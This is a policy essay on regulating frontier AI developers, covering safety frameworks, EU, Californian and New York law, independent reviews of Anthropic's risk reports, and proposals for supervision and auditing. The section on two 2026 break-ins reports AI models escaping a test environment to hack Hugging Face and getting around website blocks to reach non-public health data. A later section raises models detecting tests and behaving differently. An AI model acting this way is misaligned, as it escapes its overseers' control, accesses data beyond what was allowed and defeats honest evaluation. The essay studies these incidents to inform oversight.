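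*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its competitors would score 54%. The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. More worryingly, the paper found that many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

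The Seoul text also allows a company to rewrite its framework, as long as it explains the change publicly. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a unilateral promise to pause training. Both companies published the changes, so they kept to the Seoul terms while loosening their commitments.

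### The case for starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues made the fullest argument for building law on these frameworks in a 2024 paper, revised in August 2025. They pointed out that legislators and standards bodies cannot yet say exactly how a developer should test a model. A model may have abilities that appear only when someone gives it the right tools or instructions. The best way to bring them out differs from one model to the next, so a test written into law for one model might be useless for another. The developer's own staff know most about how to bring out these abilities.

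They therefore recommended starting with a principle, for example that developers must reduce risks to an acceptable level. A developer could comply by writing a good safety framework, and the regulator would judge whether it was good enough.

They wanted more detail in some requirements than in others. They thought reporting requirements could be specific from the beginning, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it, but that requirements for testing models should stay abstract. Security against theft fell in between, since government security agencies know a lot about protecting secrets but less about protecting AI models.

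The principles were the first of three recommendations. The second was close oversight, with powers to investigate a developer and correct its practices. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. The third was that governments should urgently build their own expertise so that they could eventually judge a safety case without outside help. The law should include more rules as good practice became clearer. Schuett and colleagues noted that American nuclear regulation had moved the other way, from detailed rules written by government experts towards a more principles-based approach.

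A government that adopts the principles without the oversight follows only the easiest part of this advice, and the FSA's record shows the risks of doing so.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a numerical threshold to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The act sets out the duties mostly as principles, using words like "adequate" that leave most of the difficult decisions until later. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models adequately secure.

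A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer following that chapter first identifies the risks a model could pose. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model, estimates each risk, and compares the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk that it has written itself, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes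 on sale.

The document an AI developer sends to the AI Office is similar to a safety case. But the developer can release its model without waiting for the AI Office's agreement, whereas an oil company may not operate a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The powers are designed for use in stages. The AI Office can first ask for documents, then examine the model if the documents leave questions open, and finally demand changes or have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

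On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, took this as a sign that a very cooperative period of supervision had ended. It is an early sign, since a request for documents tests only whether the office can obtain the facts. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

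### California, New York and Illinois

California passed a narrower AI law after a broader bill failed. In 2024 its legislature approved SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then set up a working group, which recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how state senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used that idea to expand another bill, SB 53. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 before it passed. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

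SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Each developer decides how to tell whether its model could cause such an incident and which safeguards would be enough.

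No state official has to approve the framework. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about its risks, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

The law therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, one company might write in its framework that it will not release any model scoring above 20% on a certain test of biological weapons knowledge unless it has added a named safeguard. Another might write only that it will apply "appropriate safeguards" to dangerous models. If each then releases a model that scores 30% and lacks the named safeguard, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that it did what it said, even though the public faces the same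 danger from both.

California could reduce this problem by insisting on more detail. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework has to address, and the state could treat a very vague answer as a failure to address the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing the law, lists how detailed a framework should be as one of the open decisions. Ziosi and colleagues defended SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence. In their view, legislating too early may lock in poor policies and waiting may leave the public exposed, and published frameworks and incident reports help governments decide what to do next.

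New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the top penalty to $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and it is creating an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

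Illinois has since enacted a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) described all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Schuett and colleagues would agree that detailed rules can't keep up, but they also wanted a regulator to judge the frameworks. Publication alone leaves that judgement to journalists, researchers and competitors.

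| Duty | Who defines acceptable risk | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments: publish a safety framework and keep to it | The developer | Outsiders, if the developer agrees | The developer | None |
| EU AI Act: assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer at first, but the Commission can disagree | The AI Office | The Commission, within the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
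| California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | The Attorney General, if he suspects a violation | No official under this law | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act: publish a safety framework and follow it | The developer | A new office in the financial regulator, and the Attorney General | No official under this law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

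### Two break-ins in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao (高, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, this incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The vetoed bill would have covered a model that acted on its own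 without hurting anyone, provided that the incident made critical harm more likely. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed that bill.

The state still had other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But prosecutors can demand documents only about incidents they already know about.

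Australia's government took much longer to hear of a break-in to one of its own systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around blocks on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. The government learned of this in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details, and his deputy said the data consisted of totals that the government had since published, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

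Neither incident appears to have injured anyone, but that is a poor reason to leave such cases out of a reporting law. A law that required reports only after an injury would not cover most of the offshore gas leaks that HSE counts, and would not have covered the methane warnings at Pike River.

### Testing the seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues based their advice on seven assumptions, and accepted that anyone who rejected one of them might reasonably want more rules from the start. Some of those assumptions have held up better than others since 2024.

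They assumed that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly. Both break-ins support this. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that dangers which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had been documented within a year. California's definition of a reportable incident was a detailed rule, and it missed an important case within seven months of taking effect. But legislators had already approved a broader definition in 2024, so the problem was at least partly political, and it is weaker evidence against detailed rules than it looks.

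The frameworks cast some doubt on the assumption that safety practices are still too new to write into specific rules. If a developer could triple the median score by copying its competitors, then some good practices already exist that most companies have not adopted. A regulator could require those now, but it would still need principles for the rest, since even the best practices combined scored only 54%.

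Developers are probably still best placed to invent new safety methods, as the paper assumed, because they have the models and can pay the highest salaries. But governments depend on them less than they did. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has become an internationally recognised centre for testing models, though it still needs developers' permission to test a model before release.

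Few people would dispute that developers' interests differ from the public's. Companies lobbied to weaken SB 53, and OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival did so first. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a company with bad incentives can stretch a vague principle or find a way around a precise rule, so this difference does not settle the choice between principles and rules.

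The assumption that regulators lack expertise and information now has the clearest support. Officials in Brussels read about one break-in on a blog, and those in Canberra did not know about the other for about three months. A late report does not prove that a company was hiding something, because the company may itself be slow to discover what its model has done. In either case, the regulator cannot act until it learns of the incident.

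The argument depends most on the assumption that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues considered assessment significantly easier. The record in other industries is less encouraging. American meat inspectors often could not evaluate a plant's safety plan, and Britain's Ministry of Defence accepted a badly flawed safety case for the Nimrod. HSE's offshore specialists did better, which shows that a regulator can assess companies' practices if it employs enough of the right people. The AI laws have barely tested the assumption so far. California does not require any official to decide whether a framework is good enough, and the AI Office could not demand answers until August 2026.

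Finally, they assumed that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty because they are few and rich. The companies still can, but the uncertainty may harm their customers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, where several of the paper's authors worked. The research found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blamed regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the British delays must have another cause, such as privacy law or a company's commercial priorities. The same causes probably account for part of the EU's figure.

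### Proposals to take back some of the decisions

Australia responded to the Medicare break-in on 10 November 2026. The government proposed that frontier AI developers wanting to operate in the country should have six duties. They would have to:

- keep security controls over how they develop and release models
- manage serious risks from those models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
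- publish their safety frameworks
- comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties, working with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The last duty follows the approach Schuett and colleagues recommended, since it lets officials add detail without going back to Parliament each time. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the break-in, including that it consider a deadline for reporting incidents and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. EconoTimes reported that the government has not said how large the penalties would be or when it will introduce a bill.

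In October, Britain's government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, require them to run their own tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. Smith explained that the power could reach a foreign developer if, say, a British energy company relied on its model, because the developer would then count as a critical supplier. She objected that the power was too broad and that the government had introduced it at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving Parliament about one day to examine it. Her objection to the timing is stronger, because a regulator that has to judge each case needs broad powers, but legislators should have time to decide what it may use them for.

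MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Officials have no general legal right of access to models, developers do not have to report incidents, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, nor does anyone have to verify their safety claims independently. No law would let officials restrict a model or stop its release, even if they concluded that it was too dangerous. The committee also wanted stronger controls on how developers train models and use them internally, safeguards for models that developers cannot recall after release, and better ways for people harmed by AI to obtain compensation.

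There was still no official definition of acceptable risk. The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. The Seoul commitments and every law in the table instead let the developer decide first.

Deciding how safe frontier AI must be will be difficult. It has no accident record like the one from which aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion standard, and nobody can say how many hours of use would be a fair test when each model differs from the last. A government could instead list abilities, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, that a model must not have without certain safeguards. Developers already set such thresholds in their frameworks. Parliament could adopt the best of them, although officials would then have to keep revising the list.

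The committee thought legislation on known risks would not be enough, so it also recommended a general duty on developers to prevent harm, much like the duty British employers have had since 1974. Its other recommendations were digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

The US federal government has at times worked against state regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Some members of Congress want more regulation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before release, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are preparing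 further bills on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes.

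## Giving an AI regulator information and expertise

The stronger AI laws proposed in Australia, Britain and the United States would need officials who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and most people with that skill work for the developers. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. That year Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays unusually well for a government body, offered between £65,000 and £145,000 for technical jobs. Its highest salary was about an eighth of OpenAI's average share award, which employees receive in addition to their salaries.

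### Who has the experts and who has access

In 2025 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly 80 times the institute's budget. A regulator doesn't need to match that spending, because testing a model takes much less computing than developing one. The institute can also use government supercomputers.

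The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many were lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Its evaluation unit had only 36 people in August 2026. Technical specialists on its usual contracts earn roughly €50,000 to €80,000 a year before allowances. The office also buys outside help, and in 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million to assess dangerous models.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Congress gave its predecessor $10 million for 2024, and ordinary federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 in 2025.

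The AI Office has the strongest legal rights of the three agencies, because it can require a developer to let it examine a model. The British institute has the most technical staff, but both it and the American centre need the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to let the American centre test their major new models before and after release.

Voluntary access has still been useful. In 2025 a small team at the American centre found two security flaws that OpenAI's own engineers had missed in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that the knowledge needed to evaluate frontier models comes from building them, so it accumulates inside the developers "and nowhere else", and outsiders fall further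 behind every year. The centre's findings are some evidence against that account, though most of the knowledge probably does accumulate inside the developers.

### Is judging easier than writing rules?

Schuett and colleagues assumed that a regulator would find it easier to assess a developer's practices than to write detailed rules for them. The best test of this assumption so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

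In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In the original version of the review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic's next report, published in August, was 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

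Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it trained the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

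Three people carried out this light review, seeing only Anthropic's internal report, and still found important weaknesses. So a small team can judge whether an argument is convincing without first writing a rule for how to test a model. Establishing that a model is safe is much harder, because one serious gap is enough to reject an argument, but a reviewer who endorses it has to be fairly sure it has none.

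A regulator's decision based on this review would depend on which of the two jobs the law had given it. METR's best guess supports letting Anthropic continue if the legal test is whether the model is dangerous, but the same review is a reason to refuse if the company has to show that the model is safe, as with British oil platforms. Either decision would soon need revisiting, because a model's limited capabilities are no longer reassuring once the developer has a more capable one. The review came out in October and covered models from July.

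METR's work on another part of the August report supports relying on judgement rather than rules. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in it. A rule that took effect at exactly double the pace would have depended on an estimate nobody could make so precisely. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

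Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning on this point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is plausible, but a company would also give it if the evidence were embarrassing.

Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that there is much to verify yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she wrote that developers' safety claims are too general to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather outside investigators produced new evidence and published as much of it as possible. If she is right, a regulator will need researchers as well as people who can read a company's documents critically,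 which makes the job harder than Schuett and colleagues implied.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has begun to organise its own safety work around safety cases. On 28 September 2026, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that an AI safety case would be hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each generation of models has new abilities.

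OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it also required one review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

People outside OpenAI can read its description of this process and compare it with the incidents the company discloses. But they can't tell whether a particular safety case is sound without also seeing the test results behind it and the reviewers' objections. OpenAI decides what its safety cases must show and whether they do. The Nimrod's safety case also went through several organisations, and anyone who knew only that would have wrongly thought the aircraft's safety was being managed well.

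Existing laws help a little. If OpenAI writes the review into its published safety framework, California's Attorney General could sue the company for skipping a review, but he would struggle to sue if reviewers approved a weak argument. The AI Office can go further by requesting the documents and assessing them itself, provided it has staff who can do so.

### What supervision would add

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments oversee AI developers roughly as they oversee large banks. A law would forbid a company from using more than a certain amount of computing to train a model unless it accepted supervision. The company would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information whenever something concerned them, read internal documents, sit in on meetings, and interview employees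 at any level.

Supervisors could use these rights without first suspecting a problem, so they might notice a security weakness before it led to a break-in. They could also learn what a company's newest model can do, and how staff are using it, before the public hears of the model. A developer may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and a regulator that looks only at new products would miss that period.

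Wills would give supervisors access to information and discretion over how to respond. At first, they might do little more than tell one developer about a safety practice that works well at another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model, or revoke the company's licence.

Bank supervision has two further features that suit AI: a dedicated team for each big firm and frequent contact. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. A team like that learns how a company makes decisions and whom to ask about them, which a visiting inspector has to work out from scratch. Large banks send supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures, and the team spends most of its time reading them. It also meets managers regularly and can ask how they became comfortable with a risky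 decision, which may reveal more than another form would.

A government can also start supervising before it knows enough to write good rules, because its staff learn while they work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommended a similar arrangement for Britain, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development.

Supervision in finance has a mixed record. The FSA and the SEC also had a team for each big firm. Those teams were much smaller than the Federal Reserve's later ones, but more staff would not have helped much while supervisors believed that growth and borrowing were for the firm to decide.

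Wills also lists several drawbacks. Discretion can produce arbitrary or biased decisions, developers may not know what they must do to comply, and an overzealous supervisor could hold back useful products. Written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce arbitrariness and bias, but each appeal would take up the time of specialists the regulator can barely afford to hire.

### A budget for five developers

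Supervising five frontier developers would cost little compared with what they spend on their models. The figures in this budget are invented, except the team size, which is the upper end of the Federal Reserve's range.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated team for each developer | 5 × 20 people × $400,000 | $40 million |
| Shared specialists in testing, security and law | 60 people × $400,000 | $24 million |
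| Computing for the regulator's own tests | Fixed sum | $50 million |
| Secure offices and computer systems | Fixed sum | $16 million |
| Total | | $130 million |

The $400,000 includes pensions and other overheads, so the average salary might be around $300,000. That is far above the ordinary federal limit but still much less than a leading developer offers.

Bank regulators commonly charge the firms they supervise, and an AI regulator could do the same. Split equally, the levy would be

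$130 million ÷ 5 = $26 million

for each developer, or 0.13% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion a year. Doubling the cost of every employee would raise the levy to about $39 million. Computing is a bigger uncertainty. If the tests cost ten times as much as planned, each developer would owe $116 million, or 0.58% of the same revenue. A levy in proportion to revenue would be easier on a small developer.

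Cost is therefore a weak objection for companies of this size. A government may find it harder to let a public official earn $300,000, or to fill 160 posts when few people in the world have the right experience.

A levy also needs protection from the companies that pay it. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the budget of the agency that failed to restrain it. Parliament or Congress could set the formula in law and make the levy compulsory, so that a developer could not reduce it by complaining about its supervisors or moving to a more lenient agency.

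### Hiring and borrowing experts

Governments have already recruited some senior people from the industry. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. The institute adds a technical allowance to normal civil service pay. Congress went further for finance, exempting bank regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale in 1989 and the SEC in 2002. Even with higher pay, the SEC assigned too few people to its investment bank programme, so an agency also has to make the work a priority.

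Wills thinks governments can attract people who would earn more elsewhere, because government jobs offer a chance to serve the public and make important decisions. An agency that can only give advice offers less of this, so giving a regulator real powers may help it recruit.

Secondment, in which a developer lends an employee to the regulator for a year or two, brings in current knowledge, while a permanent official's knowledge can quickly become outdated in this field. But a secondee expects to return to the developer and may own shares worth more than several years of a public salary. The regulator would have to keep secondees away from decisions about their employer and from its competitors' secrets, which would leave them little supervisory work when there are only five companies to supervise. They could still train officials and design tests. Universities and nonprofits could supply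 people with fewer conflicts of interest, though those people may know less about how developers work internally.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The regulator could also leave much of the checking to private auditors. OpenAI has backed two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Standards would help exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer that can choose among the competent ones still has a reason to pick the most lenient.

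Before the financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities chose which credit rating agencies would rate them and paid for the ratings. Investors relied on these ratings, and so did regulators when they set capital requirements. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year.

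The agencies' models were also poor, so payment by issuers was not the only reason for the bad ratings. Older evidence better isolates the effect of payment. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match.

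Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For one common pollutant, the auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true share was 59%. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy by assigning some factories a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much was due to the random choice, the fee or the repeat measurements. The safety of an AI model is also harder to measure a second time than smoke is.

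British financial regulators can similarly order a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, and can choose the expert themselves. An AI regulator with that power could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer, and pay them from the levy.

The developers' present arrangements are weaker. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own its shares or depend on it financially. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that six METR researchers would have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any right to block what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how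 it builds its models. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This is much better access than METR had for its October review, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners do not need the bank's permission to be there.

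*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. A financial auditor with such close ties might have to withdraw.

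METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that the ties have not silenced it. The point about authority is harder to answer, since a developer's goodwill can end when a finding would cost the developer money. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who don't need a developer's cooperation to get access and don't take money from the organisations they evaluate. Only a government can guarantee that kind of access. To check the evaluators themselves, Cotra suggests making them publish their methods and evidence so that other scientists can see who did careful work.

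### Tests the developer does not control

A regulator with good access can still be misled if it relies on tests that a company knows how to pass. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States under an outcome-focused rule that set a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides. Laboratories measured compliance by running each model through a standard driving cycle on rollers. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised this procedure from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road.

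The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They expected American diesels to be clean enough to serve as an example for Europe, and were not looking for fraud. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The same Volkswagens had passed tests in the California regulator's laboratory.

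The results came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models. It had installed software to cheat emissions tests in about 11 million cars worldwide. In 2017 the EU began to require road tests for new models.

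The university team had less money than Volkswagen and knew less about the engines, but it had the advantage of using a test that the company had not designed and the car's software did not detect. AI models may also detect tests and behave differently during them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

A regulator can get some of the same advantage with released models by buying access and sending its own questions without identifying itself. For models that only the developer's staff can use, it needs the legal right to run unannounced tests and examine records of ordinary work, which are the closest equivalent to measurements on the road. Supervisors could also choose the sample themselves instead of accepting the company's examples.

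Independent tests would also catch honest mistakes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to detect dangerous requests, and had to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, but an outside team that regularly sent the model forbidden requests might have found it within weeks, depending on which uses the gap affected.

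### Secrets and closeness

Supervisors would see information valuable to rival companies and foreign governments, which would make them a target for spies and hackers. Confidential information has leaked from supervisors in finance. In 2014 a former Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained confidential supervisory documents from a contact still working at the bank's regulator, the New York Fed. Goldman later paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36 million to the Federal Reserve.

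The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit what officials take away. They could read the most sensitive material at the developer's offices, on machines that record who opens each file. They would seldom need the model itself or the exact training methods, and could ask for these only when a particular risk depended on them. Refusing access altogether would be a poor way to protect secrets, because developers already share some of them with private evaluators. An official bound by secrecy law can also examine evidence that a company would redact from a public report. The public then has to trust the official, so it would help if an auditor or a legislative committee could see the same evidence.

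Closeness to the company is a more serious danger, because supervision depends on it. A supervisor may hope for a job there or come to see the world as its managers do. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the crisis. One employee told his team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Staff described a reluctance to challenge banks and to speak up in front of their own superiors.

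AI supervisors would feel the first temptation more strongly because developers pay so much. A two-year ban on joining a supervised company after leaving the regulator would reduce it. But the ban could cost a good engineer several million dollars, and many would refuse to work for the regulator as a result. A shorter ban with full pay would cost the government more but make recruiting easier.

Rotating staff helps with the second problem. America's nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants but limits how long each can stay at one site, usually to seven years. AI changes so quickly that a regulator might rotate its staff sooner, though each move would lose some of the knowledge that makes a dedicated team useful. The regulator could also keep a few specialists outside the company teams to examine the same question at all five developers. A supervisor who has grown used to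 one company's weak monitoring would then have to explain to them why the other four do better.

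## Giving an AI regulator the power and the will to act

ASIC was slow to sue banks over fees it already knew about, and FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts on the 737 MAX. An AI regulator with full access to developers and plenty of good engineers could still fail in these ways. A law can't guarantee that officials will confront a company, but it can change what they and their agency stand to lose by doing so.

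### Money, leaders and purpose

The Environment Agency lost much of its funding while Southern Water's staff were manipulating pollution samples. A compulsory levy on developers would protect an AI regulator from such cuts, but only if the regulator could spend the money without yearly approval. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies, paid for their own regulator, but Congress voted each year on how much the regulator could spend. The regulator reported in 2006 that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to cut the regulator's budget unless its director was replaced. Congress ended the yearly vote in July 2008, but both companies collapsed and came under government control that September, before anyone could tell whether the change would have helped.

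Protected funding doesn't help much if the head of the agency doesn't want to use it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve rather than from Congress's annual appropriations. In February 2025, a new acting head told the bureau's staff to stop almost all work and declined the next payment. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

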